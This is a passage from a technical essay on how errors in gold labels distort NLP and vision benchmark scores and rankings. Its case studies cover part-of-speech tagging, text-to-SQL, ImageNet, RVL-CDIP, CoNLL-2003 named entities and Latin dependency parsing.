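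He concludes that with good instructions language models are "effectively flawless" at tagging. Eighteen mismatches by a small model can't support that, especially without a count of how many were defensible. His observation is still plausible, and Tichý and colleagues report similar cases in other tasks. When models decided whether Old English nouns were singular or plural, most mismatches in the best runs involved "to handa", a phrase about possession that contains the word for "hand". The models treated it as singular for sound grammatical reasons. Accepting their answer would raise the best accuracy from about 98% to over 99%.

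Reviewers count some repeated mismatches as errors rather than excusing them as differences in convention. Gladstone, Fang and Stewart (2025), in *Ground Truth Generation for Multilingual Historical NLP using LLMs*, had language models tag historical texts and then checked samples by hand. They judged 96.47% of GPT-4o's French tags and 98.95% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's Chinese tags correct. GPT-4o regularly tagged the French negative "pas" as a particle, which they counted as an error because they required an adverb. A short instruction could probably correct this.

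These two figures may be somewhat high. The reviewers started from the models' tags, which may have anchored their judgments, and the Chinese data included only sentences that the model had tagged identically twice. In a fairer check, people see both labels wherever a model and the benchmark differ. *THIVLVC* (2026) reports such a check for Latin parsing, in which two annotators compared a language-model system's analyses with the gold ones. When both annotators preferred the same analysis, they chose the system's 89 times and the gold one 78 times, a difference that chance could easily explain.

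## How label errors can change which system ranks first

Many people use benchmark scores to find out which of two systems is better. For that purpose, a wrong gold label matters only if it affects the two systems differently. If both systems repeat the error, or both give the right label, their scores shift by the same amount and the gap stays the same. The gap changes when one system repeats gold errors where the other gives the right label.

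### The condition for a reversal

Suppose two taggers label 100,000 tokens, of which 3,000 have a wrong gold label:

| Tokens | Tagger A | Tagger B |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label right, tagger right | 95,500 | 95,700 |
| Gold label wrong, tagger repeats it | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Gold label wrong, tagger right | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Gold label wrong, tagger makes a different error | 300 | 300 |
| Matches with the gold labels | 97,000 | 96,700 |
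| Correct labels | 96,700 | 97,400 |

Tagger A scores 0.3 points higher than tagger B on observed accuracy but 0.7 points lower on true accuracy. Among the tokens with wrong gold labels, A repeats the error on 500 more than B does, and B gives the correct label on 500 more than A does. Each of these differences shifts the observed comparison by half a point in A's favour. In sentences of 24 tokens, the compounding rule turns A's observed lead into about 3.5 points of sentence accuracy and its true deficit into about 8.5 points.

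If B had also repeated 1,500 gold errors and been right on 1,200, it would have led by 0.2 points on both measures. This only requires the two taggers to repeat the same number of gold errors, not the same ones.

In the accuracy model, let r stand for (1 − u)p, the share of gold errors that a tagger repeats. Subtracting one tagger's equation from the other's gives:

x₁ − x₂ = (K₁ − K₂) + C[(u₁ − r₁) − (u₂ − r₂)]

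The order reverses when the last term is negative and larger in magnitude than the observed lead. If each tagger either repeats the error or gives the correct label wherever the gold label is wrong, the order reverses when the share of gold errors that the leader repeats exceeds the other tagger's share by more than (K₁ − K₂)/2C. A lead of more than 2C cannot reverse, however the taggers label the tokens with gold errors.

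Gold errors that no tagger can predict shrink the observed gap between two taggers but reverse it only by chance. If both taggers err independently of the gold errors and have the same p, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − C − Cp. With C at 3% and p at 0.67, the observed gap is 95% of the true gap.

*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for the safety of language models in different countries, simulated errors of this kind by flipping labels at random 1,000 times, at rates based on observed disagreement. The ranking of the models hardly changed. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, was between 0.933 and 0.975. As the paper points out, this doesn't rule out systematic bias, the kind of error that can reverse a ranking.

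### Two taggers with overlapping ranges

Padró and Màrquez applied their model to two taggers of their own. One used only pairs of neighbouring tags and matched 91.35% of the gold labels on ambiguous words. The other used triples of tags and some automatically learned rules, and matched 92.82%. The usual 95% confidence intervals separate the two scores, but these intervals account only for the chance selection of test words, not for errors in the labels.

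With a gold error rate of 3% and their "reasonable" limits on u and p, the first tagger's true accuracy could range from 90.75% to 94.05%, and the second's from 92.22% to 95.60%. Because the ranges overlap, Padró and Màrquez do not call the second tagger better. It may only have adapted better to the noise in the corpus.

This test is very cautious because it assumes each tagger can take its most extreme values regardless of the other. The second tagger would have to repeat a share of the gold errors about 25 points larger than the first tagger's under the simpler condition above, for example 60% against 35%, which is a big difference for two taggers trained on the same text. But if the gold errors are concentrated on ambiguous words, so that C for these words is nearer 7%, a difference of 10.5 points would be enough.

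### A reversal found by hand

In *An Investigation into Improving Part-of-Speech Tagging*, Dickinson reports an apparent reversal between two real taggers. He started with TnT, a standard tagger, and changed the tags in its training text to show which other tags a word could take. For instance, "ago" was tagged as an adverb that could have been a preposition. After tagging, a program converted the new tags back to Penn tags. The modified tagger scored 96.66% on the development sections, compared with 96.48% for the original.

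Dickinson then drew 100 mismatches at random from each tagger's output, removed the tags, and decided the right tag from Santorini's guidelines alone:

| | Original TnT | Modified TnT |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatches in the development sections | 4,634 | 4,399 |
| Tagger right, gold label wrong (of 100) | 36 | 20 |
| Both tags defensible (of 100) | 7 | 9 |
| Observed accuracy | 96.48% | 96.66% |
| Estimated true accuracy, at most | 97.99% | 97.63% |

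The estimates are maximums because they leave out gold errors that the tagger repeated. The original tagger's estimate is 0.36 points higher, so the modification seems to have made the tagger worse while raising its score.

The samples are too small to establish this. Scaling them up gives estimates of about 2,640 real errors for the original tagger and 3,120 for the modified one. The difference of about 480 has a standard error of about 300, so it is 1.6 standard errors from zero. Two equally accurate taggers would produce a difference at least this large about one time in nine.

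A footnote in the paper gives a reason to think the true difference is larger. Both taggers face the same gold errors, so the one that is right on fewer of them must repeat more, unless it makes more errors of a different kind. Each gold error found among the mismatches therefore counts twice in the comparison. On this reckoning the original tagger leads by about 0.9 points, or 2.0 standard errors. (The footnote uses 45% for the original tagger where the text has 36 and 7; the calculation here uses 43%.)

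A third sample, however, suggests that the original tagger's high share of acceptable mismatches may be due to chance. Dickinson also trained TnT on text in which a program had changed 3,533 tags to make them more consistent. This version scored 96.46%, and 33 of its 100 sampled mismatches were acceptable, compared with 29 for the modified tagger and 43 for the original. If the original's real share were also 33%, the estimated maximums for the original and modified taggers would be almost equal.

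Dickinson warns that random samples can contain different mixes of problems, and the sample for the retrained version had 30 cases involving the main verb tags, while the sample for the original had 18. The reversal between TnT and its modified version is plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive.

A more efficient way to compare two taggers is to judge only tokens that they tag differently. Where they give the same tag, they are both right or both wrong, so those tokens don't affect the difference in their true accuracy. If they tagged 2,000 tokens differently, judging a random sample of 200 would estimate the difference with a standard error of at most about 140 tokens, less than half that of Dickinson's comparison for the same number of judgments. This method would also account for gold errors that only one of the taggers repeated, which a check of mismatches misses.

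### Database queries

Much larger changes in rank appear in text-to-SQL, where a system turns a question in ordinary language into a query in the database language SQL. A system's query counts as correct if it returns the same result as the benchmark's gold query for that question. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) from BIRD, a widely used benchmark, and in 76 of the 121 Spider 2.0-Snow items with public gold queries (62.8%).

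A language-model agent first tested each gold query against its database and reported any problems. Two authors independently checked every item the agent flagged, and all four discussed the cases where the two disagreed. They then looked for similar mistakes in other items, and for BIRD they added the errors from an earlier audit. Items that the agent passed got a less systematic check, so the error rates may be too low.

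These rates cover more than C because they also count ambiguous questions as errors. Ambiguity affects 78 of the 263 faulty BIRD items. Others have a plain mistake, such as a gold query that includes kindergarten when the question asks about grades 1 to 12.

To measure the effect on rankings, Jin and colleagues drew 100 of BIRD's 1,534 development items at random and corrected the 48 that had errors. They ran 16 open-source systems on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and systems moved five places on average and nine at most. The table shows seven of the 16 systems, with ranks in brackets. In the last column, only the gold queries are corrected, not the questions.

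| System | Original items | Fully corrected | Only gold queries corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 73% (1) | 71% (7) | 69% (13) |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 71% (2) | 69% (11) | 71% (7) |
| GSR | 66% (4) | 68% (13) | 75% (3) |
| GenaSQL | 64% (6) | 81% (1) | 75% (3) |
| CHESS | 62% (7) | 81% (1) | 80% (1) |
| MAC-SQL | 58% (14) | 75% (5) | 70% (10) |
| SFT CodeS-15B | 56% (15) | 52% (16) | 58% (15) |

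The ranking of the 16 systems on the original 100 items correlated strongly with their ranking on the full development set (0.85), but only weakly with their ranking on the corrected items (0.32). With so few systems, the true value of the second correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.7.

Full correction changes the systems' inputs as well as the labels. Jin and colleagues reworded 19 questions and corrected the background information supplied with 17. GSR falls nine places after full correction but rises one place when only the gold queries are corrected, so wrong gold queries alone can't explain its fall. Correcting only the gold queries still changes the ranking substantially. The resulting ranking has a correlation of 0.39 with the original, calculated from the published scores, and the original leader falls to 13th.

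Two items illustrate the condition for a reversal. In both gold queries, the annotators had left out DISTINCT, the instruction that stops a query from counting the same thing twice. CHESS included it and was marked wrong, while SFT CodeS-15B made the annotators' mistake and was marked right. Correcting the two queries changed the gap between the systems by four items out of 100.

SFT CodeS-15B and DTS-SQL, two of the four systems whose scores fell after full correction, were both trained specifically for text-to-SQL. They may have learned the annotators' habits in training. That can't fully explain the drops, because OmniSQL was also trained for the task and gained nine points.

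The large changes in rank also reflect how close the original scores were. Ten of the 16 systems scored between 58% and 65% on the original items, so getting a few more items right could move a system past several others. With 100 items, each score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points. The experiment shows that the leaderboard is unreliable, but it can't show which system is best.

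### Whether stronger systems copy more errors

Label errors are most likely to change a ranking when the top systems rank highly partly because they learned the labels' mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) drew attention to this possibility in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across ten test sets. They also compared 34 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they corrected or removed the wrong labels they had found, the ranking on the whole test set stayed largely the same.

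The order was very different on the mislabelled images alone. NASNet, a large network, ranked first of the 34 when scored against the original labels for these images and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. A classifier that repeats more of the wrong labels has fewer chances to give the right ones, so some reversal is expected on this subset. It is more informative that the large network repeated more of the wrong labels than the small one did.

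The way the researchers found the errors may exaggerate the contrast. They used ResNet-50, another network from the same family, to flag doubtful images and suggest new labels, which people then confirmed or rejected. Because ResNet-50 proposed the corrected labels, they could favour similar networks. ResNet-50 itself rose to second place on this subset.

Northcutt and colleagues also calculated how common such images would have to be to change the overall order. They gradually removed correctly labelled images, which raised the share of mislabelled ones from 2.9%. When that share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook ResNet-50 on corrected labels. There were then about ten correctly labelled images for every mislabelled one, so ResNet-18's advantage on the mislabelled images must have been about ten times its disadvantage on the rest.

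*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a reversal on a whole test set without any such adjustment. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 types such as letters and invoices. Seven annotators reviewed the labels over about two years and judged 10.5% of them wrong. On the original test labels, LayoutLMv3, a neural network that reads a page's text, layout and image, scored 94.8%, and a much simpler linear classifier, given word statistics and image features, scored 93.1%. On the corrected labels, the linear classifier scored 94.8% and LayoutLMv3 scored 94.6%.

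LayoutLMv3 was still 0.4 points better on the pages whose original labels were right, a lead of about 140 pages. It lost that lead on 1,166 pages whose labels the researchers had changed. LayoutLMv3 repeated the old label on 75.8% of these pages and gave the new one on 15.7%. A version of the linear classifier that used only word statistics repeated the old label on 56.8% and gave the new one on 34.6%.

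The order changed back when Larson and Leach retrained both systems on corrected labels, with LayoutLMv3 ahead by 97.5% to 97.1%. The earlier reversal therefore applied to the two systems as originally trained, and doesn't mean that the simpler method is better. The ranking on corrected test labels matters to someone choosing which of those trained systems to use, but a researcher choosing which method to develop would learn more from the ranking after retraining.

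### Rankings that survive correction

Correcting many wrong labels in a benchmark can leave the ranking of systems nearly unchanged. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. About a third of those taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Guo rescored 103 classifiers on that part of the benchmark, accepting only the classes that people had found in each image. Kendall's tau between the original and new rankings, a measure of how many pairs of models keep their order, was 0.93, and no top-ten model moved by more than two places.

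On a sample from the whole benchmark, where two language models supplied the corrections, Kendall's tau was 0.90, which means that about one pair of classifiers in 20 changed order. The 103 classifiers form 5,253 pairs, so roughly 260 comparisons came out differently even though the ranking as a whole looks stable. A high correlation across many systems is therefore weak evidence that two systems with close scores would keep their order.

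Correcting labels can also change comparisons between groups of systems. Guo examined whether 22 classifiers trained on captioned images did better on ImageNet-Hard than their ordinary accuracy would predict. They did 3.7 points worse than predicted on the original labels but 2.1 points better on the corrected ones. On the part of the benchmark that people had relabelled, however, they did worse than predicted both before and after correction.

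Differences between the benchmarks help to explain why rankings held in one case and broke down in another. The ImageNet-Hard comparison covers a broad range of classifiers, from older networks to models trained on billions of images, while most of the text-to-SQL systems had similar scores. The same contrast exists in tagging. The next table takes three pairs of taggers from Gorman and Bedrick's comparison on the original Penn labels. It shows how many percentage points more of the gold errors the leader would have to repeat for the order to be wrong, if each tagger either repeats or corrects every gold error:

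| Comparison | Observed lead | If 3% of gold labels are wrong | If 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford over LAPOS | 0.13 points | 2 points | 7 points |
| Flair over Stanford | 0.39 points | 7 points | 20 points |
| Flair over TnT | 1.28 points | 21 points | 64 points |

On RVL-CDIP, the share of wrong labels that LayoutLMv3 repeated was 19 percentage points higher than the word-only classifier's share. A difference of that size would reverse the first comparison at either error rate, but the second only at the higher rate. It would not quite reverse the third, even at the higher rate.

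## Named entities and parse trees

A part-of-speech tag applies to a single token. A named-entity label can cover several tokens, as when an annotator marks "Elsevier N.V." as the name of one company. Other labels link two words, as when a parser records that "Dutch" modifies "group". A wrong gold label of either kind can cause a correct prediction to be scored as an error, just as a wrong part-of-speech tag can, but it lowers the score by a different number of points and affects a different share of sentences.

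### Scoring names

Named entity recognition means finding the names in a text and classifying what they refer to. The best-known test for it is CoNLL-2003, a set of Reuters news articles from 1996 in which annotators labelled people, locations, organisations and miscellaneous names. Under its rules, the Vinken sentence has three entities: "Vinken" (person), "Elsevier N.V." (organisation) and "Dutch" (miscellaneous, like other adjectives of nationality).

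The data files still give every token a tag. In the scheme that *Introduction to the CoNLL-2002 Shared Task* sets out, the first token of an organisation's name gets B-ORG, any later tokens get I-ORG, and tokens outside names get O. But the score depends on whole names. Under the rules in *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, an entity is correct only if it matches the gold entity exactly. Precision is the share of a system's entities that are correct, and recall is the share of gold entities that the system found. The F1 score combines them:

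F1 = 2 × correct entities / (entities the system marked + entities in the gold labels)

A system that marks only "Elsevier" as the company's name, but gets everything else in the Vinken sentence right, matches 12 of 13 token tags. Two of its three entities are correct, so its F1 is 4/6, or 67%. If it missed the company altogether, it would match only 11 tags, but its F1 would rise to 4/5, or 80%, because a wrong boundary counts as both a false positive and a missed entity, while an omission counts only as a missed entity.

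Errors in the gold labels lower a correct system's score in the same way. *Identifying Incorrect Labels in the CoNLL-2003 Corpus* (Reiss, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Norwegian skier Ingeborg Helen Markein, whose gold label covers only "Ingeborg Helen". A system that marks her full name gets one false positive and one false negative. Elsewhere the gold labels mark "Wednesday" as an organisation, and a system that correctly ignores it gets only a false negative. Some errors come from the software that split the articles into sentences. It put a break inside "Berlin Grand Prix", so the gold labels have two wrong entities instead of one correct one.

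### Four corrections of one test set

At least four groups have published corrected versions of the CoNLL-2003 test set. Wang, Shang and colleagues (*CrossWeigh*, 2019) hired five annotators, had two of them check each sentence, and changed labels in 186 of 3,453 sentences. Reiss and colleagues reviewed labels that groups of trained models disagreed with, and judged 421 of 5,648 wrong. Rücker and Akbik (*CLEANCONLL*, 2023) started from the Reiss version and linked names to Wikipedia pages to check their types. Rueda, Álvarez Mellado and Lignos (*CoNLL#*, 2024) resolved differences between earlier corrections and added their own.

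| Version | Reported change to the test set | Original guidelines | Faulty sentence breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 5.4% of sentences | kept | left in place |
| Reiss and colleagues | 7.5% of entities | partly changed | some repaired |
| Rücker and Akbik (CleanCoNLL) | 9.4% of entities, 14.2% of sentences | changed | some repaired |
| Rueda and colleagues (CoNLL#) | 457 token tags | kept | repaired throughout |

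Reiss and colleagues compare their error rate directly with Wang's, although theirs is a share of entities and Wang's is a share of sentences. Excluding errors in sentence and token boundaries lowers their rate from 7.5% to 6.2%, which they describe as 0.78 points above Wang's 5.4%. If their errors were spread over sentences as CleanCoNLL's changes are, errors in 6.2% of entities would affect about 9% of sentences, and the gap would be closer to four points.

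CleanCoNLL changes 14.2% of test sentences, more than two and a half times the share changed by Wang and colleagues, and much of the difference comes from changes to the guidelines. In "Japan began the defence of their Asian Cup title", the original rules label "Japan" as a location, although it refers to a football team. Wang and colleagues kept that rule. In CleanCoNLL, Rücker and Akbik labelled national teams as organisations, to match club teams. Reiss and colleagues did so in only some sentences. CleanCoNLL also gives a single type to entities whose labels had varied, such as airports and hospitals, which are now always organisations.

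A single convention can account for a large share of the changes. Rücker and Akbik at first labelled adjectives such as "Italian" by what they referred to, for example a team or a country, and 14.9% of labels in the whole corpus differed from the originals. When they restored the old rule, which labels all such adjectives as miscellaneous, the share fell to 7.0%. Many of the labels changed in CleanCoNLL were correct under the original guidelines, so its figures are not strictly estimates of the gold error rate. The figures also leave out names that Rücker and Akbik deleted, because they cover only entities in the new version.

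The corrected versions differ from one another about as much as they differ from the original. CoNLL# differs from CleanCoNLL on 622 test-set tokens and from the original on 457. When Rueda and colleagues compared their draft with the Reiss version, they adopted the Reiss label in only 5% of disagreements, mostly because they wanted to keep the original guidelines.

People often disagree about what counts as a name. *Universal NER v2* (2026), which covers 19 test sets in many languages, reports an average F1 of only 0.741 between human annotators. The best of three language models reached 0.497 against the human labels. In one English set, people marked 682 entities and a GPT model marked 1,262, apparently because the model included general references to organisations. Language models' labels match the reference better on text from CoNLL-2003, where *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for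 Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.75 to 0.85. In the best set of labels, 57% of the errors were wrong types or partly wrong boundaries, both of which count twice.

### Few names per sentence

The test set has only 1.6 entities per sentence, so wrong entity labels have little chance to compound within a sentence. Many of its sentences are very short. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) describes an article of betting odds for a football match in which every line, such as "Draw: 9-4", counts as a sentence. Rueda and colleagues counted 73 test articles, out of 231, that contain only such tables below the headline, and another 19 that contain some.

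The compounding rule, with entities in place of tokens, predicts the share of sentences that CleanCoNLL changed quite well:

| | Whole corpus | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Entities per sentence | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Entity labels changed | 7.0% | 9.4% |
| Sentences changed, predicted | 11.7% | 14.9% |
| Sentences changed, observed | 10.3% | 14.2% |

The predictions are slightly too high, as they were for taggers. Some sentences have many names and others none, and changes also cluster, for instance when one sentence mentions two national teams. But with so few names per sentence, clustering can't make much difference. Even if each changed label were in a different sentence, the changes would affect only 15.4% of sentences. In tagging, an error rate of 9.4% would leave at least one wrong label in 91% of 24-token sentences.

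The rule does worse when applied to tokens. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) compared the original tags with CleanCoNLL's on 301,353 tokens and found that 1.20% differ. Sentences average 14.6 of these tokens, so the rule predicts changes in 16.2% of sentences, well above the observed 10.3%. The prediction is too high because the tokens of a name tend to change together. If annotators relabel "William Hill" from a person to a bookmaker, two tags change but only one sentence does. Counting whole entities is a better way to predict errors per sentence, since the annotator makes one decision about each.

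Systems' own errors also affect a smaller share of sentences in entity recognition than in tagging. Ignoring false positives, a system that gets 94% of entities right would get all of them right in about 90% of sentences. The best neural tagger discussed above matched the test labels on 97.57% of tokens, but on less than 60% of whole sentences.

### How the corrections changed scores

Two of the corrections moved the same systems' scores in opposite directions. Both groups tested Flair and Pooled Flair, neural systems trained on the original labels:

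| Correction | System | F1 on original test labels | F1 on corrected test labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Flair | 92.87% | 93.89% |
| Wang and colleagues | Pooled Flair | 93.14% | 94.13% |
| Reiss and colleagues | Flair | 91.65% | 91.42% |
| Reiss and colleagues | Pooled Flair | 93.22% | 92.56% |

The systems had more often given the new label than the old one where Wang and colleagues changed a label, but the reverse was true where Reiss and colleagues changed one. The guidelines are the most likely reason. A system trained on the original text has learned to label Japan's football team a location, so it loses points when the test labels change to organisation. Repaired sentence breaks are a less likely cause, because Rueda and colleagues repaired more of them and scores on their version, CoNLL#, rose. LUKE, the best of the three systems they tested, went from 94.44% to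 97.10% without any retraining, and the other two also gained over two points. However, one person did all the adjudication, so these gains depend on that person's reading of the guidelines.

On the Reiss version, correcting only the training labels or only the test labels lowered Pooled Flair's score to 92.56%, but correcting both raised it to 94.04%. Correcting both also gave the highest score in Manning's experiment on the Penn Treebank.

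The choice of labels to check can also push scores up. Stanislawek, Wróblewska and colleagues (2019), in *Named Entity Recognition*, reviewed the entities that at least one of five systems got wrong, and corrected the gold label where they were sure it was an error. All five systems gained 0.6 to 1.0 points. This procedure misses any gold error that all five systems repeated, and correcting those errors would have lowered all five scores.

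Rücker and Akbik retrained four systems on each version of the corpus:

| System | Original | CleanCoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Flair | 92.77% | 94.21% |
| ACE | 93.56% | 95.89% |
| Biaffine | 93.84% | 97.08% |
| FLERT | 93.94% | 96.98% |

Biaffine and FLERT, which both use a large pre-trained language model, scored about three points higher on CleanCoNLL than on the original labels, while Flair gained less than one and a half. FLERT's lead over Flair grew from 1.2 points to 2.8, so the original labels had hidden much of the difference between the two models.

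FLERT and Biaffine had probably also learned conventions in the original labels that CleanCoNLL later replaced. Both scored about 94% F1 on the original test set, but a system that reproduced CleanCoNLL exactly would score only 91% to 93% against the original labels of the whole corpus. (The range reflects 690 entities that Rücker and Akbik could not match between the versions.) Such a system would probably score even lower on the test set, where they changed a larger share of the labels.

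Rücker and Akbik examined 100 of FLERT's errors on each version. On the original labels, 47% of these "errors" were correct predictions, compared with 31% on the Reiss version and 6% on CleanCoNLL. If the sample from the original labels is typical, giving FLERT credit for those predictions would raise its original score from 93.9% to about 96.8%, close to its score on CleanCoNLL after retraining.

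Rücker and Akbik judged these errors themselves after writing the new guidelines and doing the relabelling, which they acknowledge is not ideal. They may have counted a label as wrong because it followed a rule they had replaced. With samples of 100, the 47% could be anywhere from about 37% to 57%, but the fall to 6% is too large to be due to chance.

*OntoKG* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial outside check on CleanCoNLL. It describes a program that classifies entities by their type in Wikidata, a public database, and compares the program's output with CleanCoNLL and with AIDA-YAGO, an older set of labels for the same articles. Among 5,429 entities that both sets link to the same database entry, the program agreed with CleanCoNLL alone in 180 cases and with the older labels alone in 23. Most of the 23 were places, such as airports and museums, that CleanCoNLL had labelled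 as organisations. The check isn't fully independent, because Rücker and Akbik had also used Wikidata to derive many of CleanCoNLL's labels.

Correcting labels can change the order of systems that have similar scores. Reiss and colleagues rescored the 16 entries from the 2003 competition and reported that the ranking did not change, but their scores show that three of the 120 pairs of entries swapped places. The original leads in these pairs were 0.11, 0.26 and 0.38 points. Wang and colleagues found that two systems tied at 90.6% were 0.4 points apart on corrected labels, but one system's score varied by more than that between training runs.

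Researchers still compare systems at this level of precision. *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026) lists four systems with F1 scores of 93.04%, 93.20%, 93.33% and 93.64% on CoNLL-2003. Each score differs from the next by less than the largest lead that the Reiss corrections reversed.

### Links between words

In a dependency tree, each word except the root is linked to the word it depends on, called its head, and the link is labeled with the grammatical relation. In "the crash hit the market", "crash" is the subject of "hit" and "market" is its object, while each "the" depends on its noun. "Hit" is the root because it depends on no other word.

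Researchers usually score parsers by the share of words with the correct link. The unlabelled attachment score requires only the right head, and the labelled attachment score also requires the right relation. Exact match, the counterpart of sentence accuracy, is the share of sentences in which every word has the right head and relation.

Exact match falls quickly with sentence length because each word adds a link that must be correct. In the experiment by Yasunaga and colleagues described above, a parser given gold tags scored 90.63% on labelled attachment. At that rate, under the compounding rule, 9% of 24-word sentences would have a completely correct tree. Gold errors compound in the same way. If 1% of words had a wrong gold head and another 1% a wrong gold relation, 38% of gold trees of that length would contain an error.

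The true share of correct trees is probably higher than the rule predicts, because links constrain each other. A tree has exactly one root, so a parser that chooses the wrong one makes at least two errors. If it takes "crash" as the root and treats "hit" as a modifier, as in "the crash hit by", both words have the wrong head. This single misreading lowers the sentence's attachment score to 3 of 5. Likewise, if the gold tree has the wrong root, a correct parser is marked wrong on at least two links.

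The level of detail in relation labels affects scores considerably. *THIVLVC* describes a system in which a language model revises the output of UDPipe, an established parser, for Latin texts. On prose by Thomas Aquinas, the system's labelled attachment score was 83.3%, but it rose to 87.9% when the scoring ignored subtypes of relations. Under the compounding rule, these scores correspond to exact-match rates of 16% and 28% for a ten-word sentence.

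Subtypes also account for much of the gap between parsers. An earlier configuration of the system, which had the annotation guidelines but no example sentences, was 6.5 points behind UDPipe on the prose when subtypes were counted, but only 2.4 points behind when they were ignored. Many of its mismatches were about how finely to label a relation, which a model can learn more easily from examples than from general rules.

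### A blind review of Latin parses

The developers of the Latin system also ran the review of gold trees mentioned earlier. Two annotators examined 300 places where the system's analysis differed from the gold tree. They saw both analyses without knowing which was which, and could prefer one, reject both, or leave the case open.

The parser's narrow lead, 89 to 78, comes from the 167 cases in which both annotators preferred the same analysis. In another 57 cases they preferred opposite analyses, and in the remaining 76 at least one annotator chose neither. When both annotators chose one of the two analyses, their kappa was 0.49, well below the 0.67 that many researchers treat as a minimum. Across all possible verdicts, it was 0.32.

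One annotator preferred the gold analysis more often, by 137 to 126, while the other preferred the parser's, by 143 to 110. If only one of them had done the review, the winner would have depended on which one it was. The authors were also reviewing their own system. Hiding the source of each analysis prevents deliberate favouritism, but reviewers who know the guidelines the system was told to follow may still prefer analyses that apply them the same way.

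The gold trees and the parser tended to fail differently:

| Fault in the analysis that both annotators rejected | Gold tree | Parser |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong head, with or without a wrong label | 49 | 25 |
| Right head, wrong relation | 17 | 24 |
| Right head and relation, wrong subtype | 23 | 29 |
| Total | 89 | 78 |

More than half of the errors in the gold trees involved a wrong head, compared with about a third of the parser's errors. The parser more often chose the right head but the wrong label. Some of these label errors came from conventions in the treebank that supplied the parser's examples. For instance, that treebank adds a place subtype to the label for "unde" ("from where"), and the test set does not.

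Some gold labels were inconsistent. The test set marks a phrase beginning with "ad" as a required argument of the verb "pertinere" ("to concern") in one sentence and as an ordinary modifier in another, although the construction is the same. Other labels were simply wrong, such as one meant for conjunctions that was given to the preposition "ex".

These results would imply a high gold error rate if the 300 cases were typical. The parser's links differed from the gold links on 16.7% of words in the prose text. Both annotators judged the gold analysis worse in 30% of the sampled cases. If that rate held for all the differences, about 5% of all words would have a faulty gold link, not counting faults that the parser repeated. But the annotators judged only which analysis was better, and the rejected one may still have been defensible in many of these cases.

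## Words with more than one defensible label

Some words have no single correct tag under either the guidelines or English grammar, so their gold labels can't be called wrong. "Publishing" in the Vinken sentence is one example. Manning gives another, "worth", which occurs 114 times in his data. Annotators tagged it as an adjective 65 times, a noun 39 times and a preposition 10 times, and the project's manuals contradict each other about how to tag it.

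Part of this variation is correct, because "worth" is plainly a noun in "net worth" and "ten dollars' worth of stamps". The difficult use is "the stamps are worth ten dollars". There "worth" follows "are" and describes the stamps, as an adjective would, but a noun phrase comes directly after it, which is normal for prepositions and very rare for adjectives. If all 39 noun tags belong to plain noun uses, the other 75 occurrences are tagged as adjectives 65 times and as prepositions 10 times. Both labels can be defended, but a tagger that always chose adjective would match 87% of these tags, while one that always chose preposition would match 13%.

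Annotators could record such doubts by giving a token two tags, but they did so for only 147 tokens. That is at most about one token in 8,000, since the *Wall Street Journal* text alone has nearly 1.2 million. Unclear cases are much more common. Extrapolating from Manning's sample gives about 430 among the tagger's mismatches in just the three development sections. The annotation method probably discouraged double tags, because accepting the program's single tag took no effort.

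### Whether better conventions remove the problem

Linguists in Helsinki argued that clear conventions could settle the label of almost every word. They worked on Constraint Grammar, in which a program lists each word's possible analyses and hand-written rules delete those that don't fit the context. Kenneth Church argued in 1992 that people could not agree on the part of speech of several per cent of words, even after discussion. Voutilainen and Järvinen (1995), in *Specifying a shallow grammatical representation for parsing purposes*, tested Church's claim on themselves. They independently chose the same analysis for 99.2% of 6,071 words. After discussion they agreed on every word, and they kept two analyses for only three. One of these was "more" in "free trade will mean you destroy more", which could be an adverb or a pronoun.

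Both of those annotators were experts, and one had helped to develop the tag set, so for *An experiment on the upper bound of interjudge agreement*, Voutilainen (1999) hired two newcomers, trained them for about 30 hours and gave them 55,724 words. They differed on 513, which gives the 99.08% agreement mentioned earlier. Each then rechecked those words alone, with decoys mixed in so that neither would simply defer to the other. This left 112 differences, most of them slips of attention. After nearly nine hours of discussion, the two still disagreed on 13 words and were both unsure about 14, a total of about one word in 2,000.

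These experiments are good evidence against Church's view, at least for this tag set. They are weaker evidence that each word has one right tag, because the tag set leaves out several of the hardest distinctions. It doesn't separate nouns from adjectives when the two have similar meanings, or the possible parts of speech of "-ing" forms, so the experts would never have had to choose between noun and gerund for "publishing". Agreement also looks higher because 59% of the words in the first experiment had only one analysis on the list. Among words with more than one analysis, the two experts initially differed on about 2%.

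Some of the conventions are also openly arbitrary. Under Voutilainen and Järvinen's manual for syntactic roles, annotators treat an "-ing" form before a noun as an adjective. This makes "publishing" in "publishing group" an adjective, which is neither of the two Penn options. The newcomers learned such rules from an expert, who compared their annotations with the expert's own and explained each difference, usually by pointing to the documentation. Voutilainen concludes that the tag set is "learnable", which describes the result accurately. Learnability may be enough for scoring, since a benchmark mainly needs annotators to label the same construction in the same way.

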